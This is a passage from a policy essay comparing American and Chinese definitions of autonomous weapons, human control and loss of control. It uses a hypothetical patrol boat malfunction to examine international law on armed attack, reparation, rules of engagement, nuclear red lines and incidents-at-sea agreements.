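An acceptable weapon may be highly autonomous, but it has to remain under human control and let people intervene at any time. Some weapons therefore fit neither the acceptable nor the unacceptable category. If jamming cuts the link to a patrol boat, for example, its operator can no longer intervene, so the boat no longer counts as acceptable. But it doesn't count as unacceptable either, because it still distinguishes between targets and has not taught itself anything new. Jamming is common enough in war that many real systems would fit neither category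 at times.

A smaller difference could affect which accidents the two governments report to each other. The teams define "unmanned system" similarly, but the American definition excludes missiles. If the governments agreed to report accidents involving unmanned systems, Chinese officials could expect to hear about a stray missile like the BrahMos, while American officials could think the agreement did not apply. American usage is also inconsistent. The US team notes that the Pentagon's dictionary defines a guided missile as an unmanned vehicle.

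### Meaningful human control

Under the American entry on "meaningful human control", operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon, and they know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their action is lawful. Designers, testers and trainers must also have done enough for the operators to control the weapon effectively. This wording comes from a primer by two scholars, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre. The Chinese team says the concept comes from scholars' papers and is not an official military term. It takes the term to mean that a human confirms the weapon's work at critical points, such as target verification and the moment before a strike.

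The American entry concerns the quality of the decision, not when someone has to make it. An officer who sends out a well-tested boat in the morning, knowing what it will meet and what it will do, might satisfy the American definition without approving any particular shot, but he would not satisfy the Chinese one. An officer who approves every shot after a two-second glance at a misleading screen would satisfy the Chinese definition but not the American one. Sun Chenghao, the Chinese participant who proposed logging errors by type, criticises this second kind of control in his reply to Sisson, where he writes that many systems with a human nominally in charge reduce that person's role to formal approval.

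The Chinese glossary is also unclear about who verifies targets. Its entry on the "chain of decision" has the AI system verify a target's identity and confirm that attacking it would be lawful, but the entry on meaningful human control assigns target verification to humans. Perhaps the machine is meant to check first and a person to check again, but the glossary does not explain this.

The American and Chinese governments prefer other phrases. American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment". In March 2026 Jiang Bin, a Chinese defence ministry spokesman, criticised the US military's use of AI and called for "human primacy", the wording used in the English version that accompanies Tencent News' *人工智能军事应用应坚持由人主导、防止失控*. Neither phrase specifies whether a person must approve each shot.

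### Loss of control

The American team defines loss of control as a context in which humans cannot direct or oversee an AI system. Its entry lists the system's misalignment and its capacity for deception or self-replication as possible causes. The Chinese definition, in Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), is broader. It covers both systems that humans cannot effectively oversee and systems that do not operate according to the objectives humans intended. Under the Chinese definition, a boat that misreads a signal lamp is out of control even if an officer could switch it off at once.

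Translation adds to the difficulty. The glossary translates the Chinese word *shikong* as "loss of control". The same word ends the headline on Jiang's remarks, but the English version of that headline says "technological runaway". An American officer who heard over a hotline that a boat had suffered a technological runaway would probably imagine something worse than a misread lamp. The glossary also mistranslates a passage on dangerous weapons knowledge. The Chinese text warns of what could happen without effective control, but the English says "Without insufficient management", which literally means the opposite. If specialists can make this mistake with months to check their work, an interpreter could easily make a similar one during a crisis.

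Li Qiang, the military law specialist who wrote the Chinese entry, suggests that two legal tests of a state's control over armed groups and individuals could apply to AI systems by analogy. A state has "overall control" of an armed group if it finances or equips the group and also organises, coordinates or plans its military actions. It has "effective control" of particular acts only if there is proof that it directly ordered them. State A equipped the patrol boat and planned its mission, so it would have overall control of the boat but not effective control of a burst that nobody ordered. If A could choose the effective control test, it could disclaim control over every malfunction, and B would have good reason to insist on the overall control test.

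### Escalation and the "out of control" crisis

In the American glossary, escalation is intentional if a state meant to cross a significant threshold or to provoke a response that would cross it. It is unintentional if the state's actions led to either result without the state intending or anticipating it. The second definition does not separate accidental from inadvertent escalation, although the two need different remedies. It also refers to a state's "actions", and it is debatable whether a burst of fire that nobody ordered is an action of the state.

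In an essay in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Xiao Qian, the deputy director of Tsinghua CISS, warns that governments may find it harder to distinguish technical malfunction, unintended escalation and deliberate attack. Her list separates malfunction from unintended escalation, so a Chinese official with it in mind might use "unintended escalation" to mean that somebody had acted deliberately and misjudged the effect. An American official could take the same words to mean an accident.

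The US team also defines an "out of control AI-powered military crisis", which can arise in two ways. A design flaw or technical failure may start a chain reaction that governments cannot halt quickly. Or a government may use an AI-powered system, whether intentionally, accidentally or without authorisation, when governments have little confidence in their ability to judge which of their actions will escalate the crisis, or whether the other side is escalating intentionally. In the second case, whether an incident fits the definition depends on what governments know. A burst of gunfire could be part of such a crisis at first, then count as an ordinary accident once A had supplied convincing evidence.

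### One burst, two verdicts

Suppose an officer of A is monitoring the patrol boat over a working link and has set it to return fire if attacked. The software mistakes the frigate's signal lamp for gunfire, and the boat fires before the officer can react. He then stops it. An investigator using the American glossary and one using the Chinese glossary would agree on all these facts.

| Question | American definitions | Chinese definitions |
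| --- | --- | --- |
| Was the boat an autonomous weapon? | Yes, despite the officer's supervision | Yes, and probably an "acceptable" one, because the officer could intervene |
| Was it under meaningful human control? | Perhaps, depending on the officer's knowledge and training and on how well A had tested the boat | No, because nobody confirmed the target before the shot |
| Did A lose control of it? | Probably not, because the officer could still direct and oversee it | Yes, because it did not do what humans intended |

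The disagreement in the last row is the most dangerous. If A used the American definition and B the Chinese one, A could truthfully say that it had never lost control of the boat. B would take this to mean that the boat had done what A intended, so A's reassurance would sound like an admission that it had meant to shoot. If the definitions were reversed, A would truthfully report a loss of control, and B might destroy the boat because it thought nobody could stop it, even though the officer had already stopped it.

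If the link had failed before the burst, both investigators would say that A had lost control, but they would disagree more about the weapon itself. The boat's status under the American definition would not change, while it would no longer meet the Chinese description of an acceptable weapon. So neither side's definitions are always stricter, and assuming that one side's are would not solve the problem. A would do better to avoid the labels and report that the boat fired, that nobody ordered it to, and that an officer has stopped it.

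### Kahl's proposal for shared definitions

Colin Kahl's proposed joint taxonomy of failures and incidents would go further than exchanging glossaries. He wants the two governments to sort the entries by risk, volume and time. Risk is the probability of an event multiplied by its seriousness, volume is the number of foreseeable situations that could produce it, and time is how soon the technology will be ready for military use. The misread lamp would rank high on time, since such boats are already at sea, and fairly high on volume, since ships flash lights for many reasons. Its rank on risk would be a guess, since the probability is unknown.

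He also wants agreed definitions of terms such as intentional and accidental disruption, so negotiators would soon have to decide what "intentional" covers. When B's frigate jams small drones and also cuts off A's boat, B intends the jamming but not the effect on the boat. If intending to jam is enough, much routine electronic warfare counts as intentional disruption. If B must also have intended the effect on the boat, any navy can jam freely and call the results accidental. Navies that rely on jamming would prefer the second definition, and those that rely on uncrewed boats would prefer the first. Two navies that rely on both might find it easier to compromise, since either definition would hurt them both.

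Another obstacle, which Kahl himself identifies, is that outsiders can hardly tell a military drone that uses AI from one that does not. B therefore often couldn't know whether an incident belonged in a taxonomy of AI failures. The governments could avoid this problem by first classifying incidents by what an observer can see, such as a collision or a shot, and adding the role of AI once an investigation has established it.

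### Russia and the UN talks

Russia does not take part in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, but it belongs to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose 128 parties have discussed lethal autonomous weapons for more than a decade. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

In November 2026 the convention's review conference in Geneva considered a proposal from Brazil, Austria and five other countries to begin negotiating a binding treaty, but the conference ended early on 21 November without a mandate to do so. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), relaying a Guardian report, attributes this outcome to Russia. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, also names the United States and Israel as opponents. Both accounts can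 be right, because several states may oppose a text while one holds out longest.

The conference instead gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The experts therefore have to decide which weapons the instrument covers without knowing whether it will be binding. Russia's opposition to a binding mandate also affects that work, because Russia could accept almost any definition in a nonbinding text, but a treaty definition would determine which weapons it had to restrict or give up. Russia may have more to lose than most states from a broad definition if CSIS is right that it has come closest to fielding a fully autonomous drone.

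Proposals for what to prohibit differ widely. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. China's working paper treats a weapon that develops in ways humans did not predict as unacceptable only if it also has the other four features. The ICRC's ban might cover a boat whose software behaves erratically in unfamiliar light, but the boat would fall far short of China's criteria.

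Even an agreed definition would be of little help to B's fleet commander. He could use it to judge whether A was allowed to have the boat, but he needs to know whether anybody ordered it to fire. A framework for incidents therefore has to classify events as well as the weapons that the UN talks cover.

### Would precise terms prevent agreement?

Diplomats could object that vague terms make agreement possible, and what happened at the Geneva conference supports them. Under its mandate, states are "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument. States that rejected the word "negotiate" could accept "elaborate", and they left the instrument's legal nature open. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a significant achievement, while the ICRC called it a missed opportunity. If the conference had insisted on settling the legal question, it would probably have produced nothing.

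Similarly, Biden and Xi could state that humans should keep "control" over nuclear weapons without first settling who must confirm what, and when. Qi Haotian of Peking University, writing in the volume by Xiao and colleagues, finds that American and Chinese positions on military AI are not fundamentally at odds in spirit. The glossaries are compatible with his view, since the differences appear only when somebody tries to apply the principles.

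Definitions also affect who gains from an agreement. An essay published by Tsinghua CISS describes the assessment of AI risk as strategic gamesmanship. It argues that American talk of "existential risks" from "frontier models" makes American companies both the source of the danger and essential partners in controlling it. The author has an interest in this reading, but it is true that governments will bargain over a definition as hard as over the rules themselves if it decides whose weapons or companies are scrutinized.

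The arguments for vague terms are strongest for political pledges, which nobody has to apply within minutes. They are much weaker for a message about a boat that has just killed two sailors, because a vague term would postpone the disagreement over its meaning until both sides had ships within range of each other. It can also hide the disagreement, so that each government believes the other has accepted its definition.

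Parallel glossaries avoid much of this conflict because they reveal differences without requiring either side to give way. The two governments could keep "human control" vague in their public statements and still exchange official definitions of the few terms an incident report would need. These should include "loss of control", with a note on whether it refers to the link, the boat's behaviour or both.

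## When may a state treat an incident as an attack?

An escalation trigger is an event that a state treats as grounds for a more forceful response, and the burst in the strait could count as one in three ways. Under international law, an armed attack gives B a right to use force in self-defence. Under military rules of engagement, a hostile act allows the frigate's captain to fire without asking his government. In politics, B's leaders may have declared a red line, an act they will not tolerate, and they will be under pressure to respond if A crosses it. The captain may well be entitled to sink the boat on evidence that would not entitle his government to sink A's missile ships.

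### Armed attack under the UN Charter

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to use force against each other. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", until the Security Council has taken the necessary measures. The International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, holds that only the gravest uses of force are armed attacks. It set out this rule in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), a case about American support for rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. The Court judges gravity by "scale and effects", and a "mere frontier incident" is not grave enough. The United States rejects this distinction and holds that any unlawful use of force can justify self-defence.

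Because the burst killed two people, it falls somewhere near the threshold for an armed attack. In *Oil Platforms* (2003), a case between Iran and the United States, the court did not rule out that the mining of a single warship might be enough. The Eritrea–Ethiopia Claims Commission, an arbitration body, held in 2005 that border clashes between small infantry units were not armed attacks even when people died. A machine-gun burst is arguably closer to those clashes than to the mining of a warship. B might therefore be unable to invoke Article 51 under the court's approach, even if A's admiral had ordered the burst, but could invoke it under the American view.

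Self-defence must also be necessary and proportionate. Once the frigate has sunk the boat, the burst is over, and B can justify hitting the missile ships only if a further attack is under way or, in the view of the United States and many other governments, imminent. So the lawyers, much like the fleet commander, have to judge whether the burst was the start of a larger attack.

### Can an unintended strike be an armed attack?

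The International Court of Justice has never ruled directly on whether an armed attack must be intentional. In *Nicaragua*, it said it had so little information about the circumstances or "possible motivations" of some armed incursions into Honduras and Costa Rica that it was difficult to decide whether they amounted to an armed attack. That implies that motive can matter, but the court did not explain how.

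The court went further in *Oil Platforms*, which concerned the American destruction of Iranian platforms in 1987 and 1988. The United States claimed self-defence because a missile had hit the *Sea Isle City*, a Kuwaiti tanker under the US flag, and a mine had nearly sunk an American frigate. The court found that the United States had not proved Iran responsible for either. It added that the missile, allegedly fired from more than 100 kilometres away, could not have been aimed at that tanker, only programmed to hit some target in Kuwaiti waters. It also found no proof that whoever laid the mine that struck another tanker, the *Bridgeton*, specifically intended to harm that ship or other American vessels.

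Taken literally, this would favor states with autonomous weapons, because a boat that A sends to attack any warship it finds is not aimed at a particular ship either. William Taft, then the State Department's legal adviser, objected in *Self-Defense and the Oil Platforms Decision* (2004) that international law does not require an attacker to have meant to harm a specific state. The court's remarks also support excusing malfunctions less than they appear to. Someone who fires a missile into a crowded anchorage intends to hit somebody, whereas nobody intended the misread signal lamp to lead to a shot.

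The *Tallinn Manual* (2013), written by a group of experts invited by a NATO-accredited cyber-defence centre, discusses a closer case, in which one state's cyber-espionage unexpectedly does serious damage to another's infrastructure. Most of the experts thought that only scale and effects, not intention, determined whether the incident was an attack, though some disagreed. But the majority conceded that the victim would have trouble showing that force was necessary. The two camps would therefore reach similar conclusions about the strait incident if B knows that nobody ordered the burst and that the boat has stopped, because force would no longer prevent anything.

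They would still disagree about a malfunction that continues. If a faulty program ashore kept sending armed boats at B's ships and nothing else would stop them, the majority's reasoning would let B destroy the control station in self-defence. Under the other view, B would need a different legal basis to strike A's territory and would have difficulty finding one.

### Reparation without an attack

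A may owe B compensation for the dead sailors even if A attacked nobody. The usual statement of the rules is the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001. They are not a treaty, but courts often treat them as customary law. Under the articles, a state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. They contain no general requirement of intent, because whether intent matters depends on the obligation. The ban on force may require it, but the rules against entering another state's airspace without permission and the rules for avoiding collisions at sea generally do not.

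Attribution is fairly simple. Under Article 7, what a state's armed forces do in their official capacity is the state's conduct even if they exceed their authority or disobey instructions, so a burst that a local commander ordered without approval is A's act. The articles do not mention autonomous machines, but a navy's boat is equipment that its own people chose to deploy. This is a reason to doubt that the "effective control" test, one of two that Li Qiang suggests in the Chinese glossary, fits this case. The court developed that test in *Nicaragua* for rebels who were not part of the American armed forces, and a patrol boat is much more like a ship's gun than a foreign militia.

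States have paid compensation for attacks they called mistakes. In 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the American frigate *Stark* with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. Iraq called it an error, the United States did not retaliate, and Iraq later paid about $27 million. In 1999 American bombs killed three people in the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The United States blamed faulty targeting, an explanation China did not accept. China did accept $28 million for the building and $4.5 million for the victims and their families, which the United States described as a voluntary payment.

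A's best excuse would be force majeure. Article 23 excuses a state when an irresistible force or an unforeseen event beyond its control makes it materially impossible to comply, as when a storm blows a military aircraft over a border. The excuse fails if the situation is due to the state's own conduct or if the state had assumed the risk. The Commission's commentary also excludes situations that a state brought about by neglect, even if the injury was accidental. Signal lamps are common at sea, so a navy's failure to test for them would probably count as neglect. The ministry that calculated 0.6 mistaken bursts a year and deployed the boats anyway had assumed the risk.

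What A owes is harder to determine if others interfered with the boat. Article 39 takes account of any wilful or negligent contribution by the injured state. If the frigate's jammer cut the boat's link, a tribunal could therefore reduce what A owes without having to decide that only one side was to blame.

| Cause of the burst | Was it an armed attack by A? | Does A owe reparation? |
| --- | --- | --- |
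| A's leaders ordered it | Yes, if it was grave enough | Yes |
| A local commander fired without approval | Probably the same, because the act is A's | Yes |
| The boat malfunctioned | Disputed | Usually, because force majeure rarely covers a foreseeable fault |
| State C spoofed the boat | Disputed, though C may have attacked both A and B | Perhaps not, unless A had assumed the risk |
| B's jamming cut the boat's link | Disputed, and B would struggle to justify force | Probably, but less |

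Rivals could avoid much of this argument by agreeing on liability without fault. The 1972 convention on damage by space objects makes the launching state pay for damage on the ground whatever the cause. After a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite scattered debris over Canada in 1978, Canada filed a claim under the convention, and the Soviet Union eventually paid three million Canadian dollars. Under a similar rule for uncrewed vehicles, A would compensate the sailors' families before anyone had established why the boat fired. Payment would not indicate whether A was guilty of an attack, so A might pay sooner.

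### If B responds by mistake

B may sink two missile ships and learn a week later that the burst was a malfunction. The 2001 articles on state responsibility do not list honest mistake as an excuse. They excuse lawful self-defence, but in *Oil Platforms* the International Court of Justice called the requirement of necessity "strict and objective" and left no room for a state's own discretion. On that view, B's sincere belief that it was under attack would not make its strike lawful.

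Some lawyers would excuse a mistake that was both honest and reasonable. The United States took a similar position after the crew of the cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter about to attack and shot it down in 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. Iran took the case to the International Court of Justice, but the two governments settled in 1996, with $61.8 million for the victims' families, so the court never decided the point.

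The strict view has an odd result if an armed attack also requires intention. A's burst would not be an armed attack, because nobody meant it, but B's reply would be one, and A could then lawfully defend itself against B. A would be in a better legal position than B, even though A's boat accidentally killed two people and B only misunderstood the accident. B therefore has a legal reason, as well as a practical one, to wait for evidence before hitting the missile ships. A has less reason to explain quickly, though a tribunal could find that A contributed to its own losses by negligently staying silent.

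### Hostile act and hostile intent

Rules of engagement tell commanders when they may use force. The unclassified section of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Standing Rules of Engagement* (2005) defines a hostile act as an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces or other designated people or property. It defines hostile intent as "the threat of imminent use of force" against any of them. Both terms also cover force, or the threat of it, that impedes the forces' mission. Officers at any level may decide that force is imminent, based on all the facts they know at the time, and imminent "does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous". Commanders have both a right and an obligation to defend their units. When time permits, they should first warn the opposing force and give it a chance to withdraw.

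If B's navy used these rules, the burst would be a hostile act whatever its cause, and the captain could sink the boat at once. The rules would treat the missile ships, and so the decision about a war, separately. Those ships have not fired, and if they are also holding their course, they have probably shown no hostile intent. B's frigates could attack them only if they fired or showed hostile intent, or if a senior authority declared A's forces hostile. After such a declaration, a crew needs only to identify a target before attacking it.

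The word "intent" is misleading here because the definition requires a threat and does not mention anyone's purpose. Officers judge the threat from conduct such as a closing course, a radar locked on to their ship or a series of ignored warnings. If a boat has a crew, this conduct is also evidence of what some people want, but an uncrewed boat's conduct may show that its gun is about to fire without showing that anyone wants it to. The captain can act on the threat alone. But if he reports that the boat "demonstrated hostile intent", which is correct under the rules, a minister could easily take it as a finding about A's government. It would be safer to report an "imminent threat, cause unknown".

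Navies have both failed to fire on attacking aircraft and fired on aircraft that were not attacking. The *Stark* never fired at the Iraqi aircraft that attacked it. Afterwards the US Navy made clear to its captains that they did not have to wait to be hit before firing, and fourteen months later the *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner.

### When software applies the rule

Some defensive guns, such as the Phalanx that many warships carry against missiles, can detect, track and fire on a target without further commands once an operator has put them in automatic mode. An officer judging hostile intent is supposed to weigh all the facts he knows, but the gun's software has only the measurements its designers chose, so it applies a rule about distance, speed and heading instead.

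A warning is hard to fit into such a rule. A boat at 40 knots covers about 1.2 kilometres in a minute. To have a minute to hail it and hear an answer before it comes within 300 metres, the captain has to start when it is about 1.5 kilometres away. In a narrow strait, harmless boats pass closer than that every day. The navy can warn almost every boat, allow less time for an answer, or let the gun fire without warning.

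The officer who switches on automatic mode has, in effect, decided in advance that every contact that fits the rule is a threat. His state remains responsible for the result. But if B's gun destroys A's boat this way, A cannot tell whether anyone chose to destroy it, which is the same uncertainty B faced after the burst.

A's instruction to return fire is also a problem because self-defence rules exist mainly to protect people, and an empty boat that shoots at a crewed ship risks lives to save equipment. American policy leaves some room for machines to defend other machines. Directive 3000.09 exempts operator-supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vessels from its senior review, provided that they select objects and not people as targets. A could have prevented the lamp accident by forbidding its boats to return fire, but B could then disable or capture them at little risk.

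### Red lines around nuclear command

The highest political thresholds concern nuclear weapons. In September 2026, Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* presented proposals by two members of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, Melanie Sisson and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University. As The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes them, Sisson wants only humans to be authorised to start an AI-enabled cyber-attack on the other country's nuclear command, control and communications or strategically important infrastructure, because the victim might be unable to tell a malfunctioning or hijacked system from an ordered attack. Jiang would bar AI from independently deciding to use nuclear weapons or autonomously attacking nuclear command systems, and would add protections for energy, finance and healthcare. He also proposes a hotline.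 Neither government has publicly endorsed these proposals. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua, in her reply to Sisson's earlier paper on types of AI crisis, likewise calls for the two countries to define their security red lines and recognise each other's.

Sisson's line restricts who may start an attack, but a human may still order one. If A kept to it, accidental intrusions into B's nuclear network should become rarer, but each remaining one would look more deliberate, as with the more reliable patrol boats. A ban on all intrusions, whoever starts them, would give B a clearer threshold. But both countries presumably want to spy on these networks, and B could not easily tell a spy from someone preparing to disable the system.

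The two governments would also have to decide which systems the line covers. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* separates nuclear command and control, meaning the president's exercise of authority over nuclear operations, from the wider system that includes communications. Covering only the first would leave out the early-warning radars and satellites whose sudden failure might frighten a government most, but covering the wider system would include equipment that also serves conventional forces and that each navy would want to attack in a war over the strait. Infrastructure is harder still, because criminals often attack hospitals and banks. A government would need to say how much damage, and what evidence of another state's involvement, would be enough to treat an incident as crossing the line.

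Jiang wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control" so that the two countries cannot use the same words to justify different degrees of autonomy. In *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, Jiang acknowledges that defining the term in practice will take more research on real military applications.

### What Biden, Trump and Xi agreed

On 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). The White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) described this as the first time the two countries had made the statement, and Dawn reported that the official Chinese summary echoed it.

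The statement covers only the decision to use the weapons. RSIS's *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability* distinguishes this from the use of AI elsewhere in nuclear command and communications, such as in the systems that warn a leader of an incoming missile. A human who keeps the final decision can still make it on bad information, and an article in War on the Rocks warns that operators may trust an AI system's output without enough scrutiny. The statement also gives neither side a trigger for responding. It describes how each will run its own forces, something the other cannot observe, and does not specify a response to a breach.

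A later understanding may go further, but its content is unclear. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The first rule would forbid A's boat to fire by itself, but the second would probably allow it, since a burst from a patrol boat is hardly a major action. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

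The agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported only that Xi had urged the two countries to ensure that AI "remains under human control". The Chinese readout of their September meeting in Washington was similar. Lonergan (2026) compares that readout with the 2024 statement in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* She advises judging the September commitments as confidence-building measures, since they came with no means of enforcement or verification.

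### Should a government publish its thresholds?

RAND proposes clearer thresholds as a remedy for inadvertent escalation, but they also show a rival how far it can safely go. *Advancing without Attacking* (Altman 2018) describes how states look for gaps in each other's red lines and take what they can without crossing those lines.

A small example illustrates both points. Suppose A can choose a provocation ranked from 1 to 10, gains as many points as its rank, and loses 100 points if war follows. If B announces that it will fight over anything ranked 8 or higher, A chooses 7 and gains 7 points. If B announces nothing, and A thinks each rank is equally likely to be the threshold, each step up adds a 10 per cent chance of war. A would then lose 10 points on average for each point it gained, so it does nothing.

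Silence works in this example because A knows that it is unsure of the threshold. But governments often feel sure of such things, and an admiral who is sure that the threshold is 8, when it is really 5, will choose 7 and start a war that an announcement would have prevented.

Many public red lines are vague. Dawn reported that Xi named Taiwan as one of four red lines at the Lima meeting, but an American admiral cannot tell from that which act near Taiwan would cross the line. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that there are still too few concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or worsen a war. Without them, officials drafting a threshold have little to test it against.

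B could publish only part of its policy, promising restraint over a lone stray, as Baliga and colleagues' model suggests, while staying vague about what would lead it to strike. The promise would also help A, because its officers would know that reporting a stray would not lead to a missile strike on them.

A would then be tempted to send strays on purpose, so B would need to attach conditions to its restraint and limit how many incidents it tolerated. It could demand automatic compensation and the withdrawal of every boat with the same software until A had fixed the fault. It could also count incidents. If A's fleet really produced 0.6 mistaken bursts a year from independent faults, it would reach three in only about 2 per cent of years, so a third burst within a year would be good evidence of either a policy or a shared defect that A had failed to fix. B would still have to decide whether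 its public would tolerate the first two. The International Court of Justice has left room for counting incidents in this way, since in both *Nicaragua* and *Oil Platforms* it considered whether a series of incidents might together amount to an armed attack.

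## What rules of behaviour could make an accident recognisable?

B could judge a stray boat more easily if it knew how A's boats normally behave. If the two navies agree on rules of conduct, and each can see the other keeping them, a departure from the rules stands out. B can then protest, move away or demand an explanation without proving what anyone in A intended.

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that A has promised to keep its boats two kilometres from B's warships. If a boat crosses that line at ten knots, the frigate's captain has five and a half minutes before it comes within 300 metres, but less than two minutes if it is travelling at thirty knots.

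The breach may also help him judge the cause. An attacker who wants surprise has a reason to obey the rule until the last moment, whereas a malfunction can cause a breach at any time. If, say, eight in ten malfunctions but only two in ten surprise attacks involved an early breach, seeing one would cut the odds of a surprise attack, relative to a malfunction, to a quarter of what they were. An early breach is therefore some evidence against a surprise attack, which B's fleet commander fears most. It is not evidence against harassment, because an officer who wanted to intimidate the frigate would also break the rule early and openly.

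### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

During the 1960s, American and Soviet warships and aircraft regularly crowded each other at sea. In May 1967 the US destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea just after flying low past the carrier *Essex*. The two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in May 1972.

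The agreement starts from the ordinary collision regulations and adds rules for things that only warships do. Ships watching the other navy must keep far enough away to avoid a risk of collision. Nobody may simulate an attack by pointing guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at a passing ship, or shine a searchlight on its bridge. Pilots may not practise attacks on the other side's ships or perform aerobatics over them. When ships manoeuvre in sight of each other, captains use the flags, lights and sounds of the International Code of Signals. The navies later added their own signals for messages the code did not cover.

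Before 1972, a gun turret swinging towards an American destroyer could easily have been a drill or a taunt. After that, captains on both sides had orders not to aim guns at the other side's ships for either reason, so it deserved more attention when one did.

The Soviet side wanted the 1972 agreement to set minimum distances between ships, but the Americans resisted, and the text only requires ships to stay "well clear". Experienced captains could judge what that meant, but software needs a number, so a similar rule for autonomous boats would have to set a minimum distance.

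The two navies also met every year to review the agreement, even after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Officers brought evidence of alleged breaches and argued about seamanship rather than their governments' motives. A captain who felt threatened could report the incident, knowing that somebody would raise it with the other navy.

According to the 2024 CNAS study, the agreement reduced the number and severity of collisions and near-collisions between the two navies but did not end them. Horowitz says that it lowered the risk of accidental conflict, "albeit mildly". Both works cite the same 1985 article by the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones, so their judgements are not fully independent. The agreement also came into force during a general thaw in relations, which might have calmed the two navies anyway.

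In February 1988 Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships in the Black Sea. The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement covers the high seas, and Moscow claimed these waters as its own. The Soviet ships had radioed beforehand that they had orders to strike, so nobody took the collisions for accidents.

### The agreements of 1989 and 2014

In June 1989 the heads of the American and Soviet armed forces signed an agreement on preventing dangerous military activities, which applied on land as well as at sea. It covered four situations: accidental entry into the other side's territory, dangerous use of lasers, interference with the other's forces in areas that both had designated for special caution, and interference with command networks in ways that could hurt people or damage equipment. An annex set out radio frequencies and procedures that local commanders could use to contact each other.

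Two of these provisions would be useful in the strait. If A and B had such an agreement, B's routine jamming could count as a dangerous activity once it cut an armed boat off from its officer. The provision on accidental entry would fit drones less well. It covers units that cross a border through circumstances beyond their control or through their personnel's unintentional actions. A drone that crosses because of faulty software has no personnel aboard who could make a mistake or use the agreed radio procedure afterwards.

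In April 2014, navies around the Pacific, including those of the United States and China, adopted the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea. This voluntary code repeats much of the 1972 agreement, adds aiming a fire-control radar to the actions to avoid, and provides standard radio phrases. Later that year, the American and Chinese defence ministries signed a memorandum on air and maritime encounters, and they added a supplement on aircraft in 2015.

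Dangerous encounters continued, although the memorandum should have prevented them. In 2018 a Chinese destroyer came within 45 yards of the American destroyer *Decatur* in the South China Sea, according to the US Navy, and in 2023 another Chinese warship cut across the bows of an American destroyer in the Taiwan Strait. CNAS counts such approaches as breaches of the international collision regulations, so Washington could call them unsafe without showing what Beijing had intended. But CNAS warns that in a crisis a government may treat a breach as a justification for escalating, so each new rule could also give governments another reason to escalate.

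The agreements restricting weapons on the border between India and China are a more hopeful example. They did not prevent deadly clashes in 2020, but soldiers fought with fists and clubs instead of guns, and CNAS thinks the agreements may have kept the death toll down. The agreements also made gunfire stand out. When somebody fired warning shots that September, the first shots on the border in decades, each government publicly accused the other within a day.

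### The collision over the Black Sea

On 14 March 2023, two Russian fighters intercepted an American MQ-9, a remotely piloted surveillance drone, in international airspace over the Black Sea. According to the US military, the fighters dumped fuel on the drone and flew in front of it, and then one of them hit its propeller. The drone's operators had to bring it down in the sea. Russia denied that its aircraft had touched the drone and said the drone had lost control while manoeuvring sharply.

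The 1972 agreement did not protect the drone because it covers only "manned" aircraft. Its definition of a ship also requires a crew.

The day after the collision, General Mark Milley, then the most senior American officer, said that the aggressive interception had been intentional but that he was not sure whether the contact was. A rule that covered drones would have made this uncertainty less important. The American video shows a fighter releasing fuel as it approaches, and under such a rule that would have been a breach whether or not the pilot meant to hit anything.

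Such a rule might not have saved the drone. According to the 2024 CNAS study, confidence-building measures probably would not have prevented the incident, because a state that wants to break an agreement can do so. Russia's defence minister nominated the pilots for awards a few days later, which suggests that Moscow had little regret about the incident.

The Pacific agreements have the same gap. As War on the Rocks explains, the definitions in the 2014 US–China memorandum seem to exclude uncrewed warships. Under the memorandum, commanders should not shine lights at a ship's bridge or lasers at people, but it has no guidance on blinding a drone's sensors or jamming its control link. The code for unplanned encounters also excludes uncrewed vessels from its definition of warships and provides no way to communicate with them. Even the ordinary collision regulations may not clearly apply, since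 legal scholars still debate whether an uncrewed platform is a "vessel", according to Global ECCO's *Uncrewed and Autonomous Systems*.

### An agreement for autonomous systems

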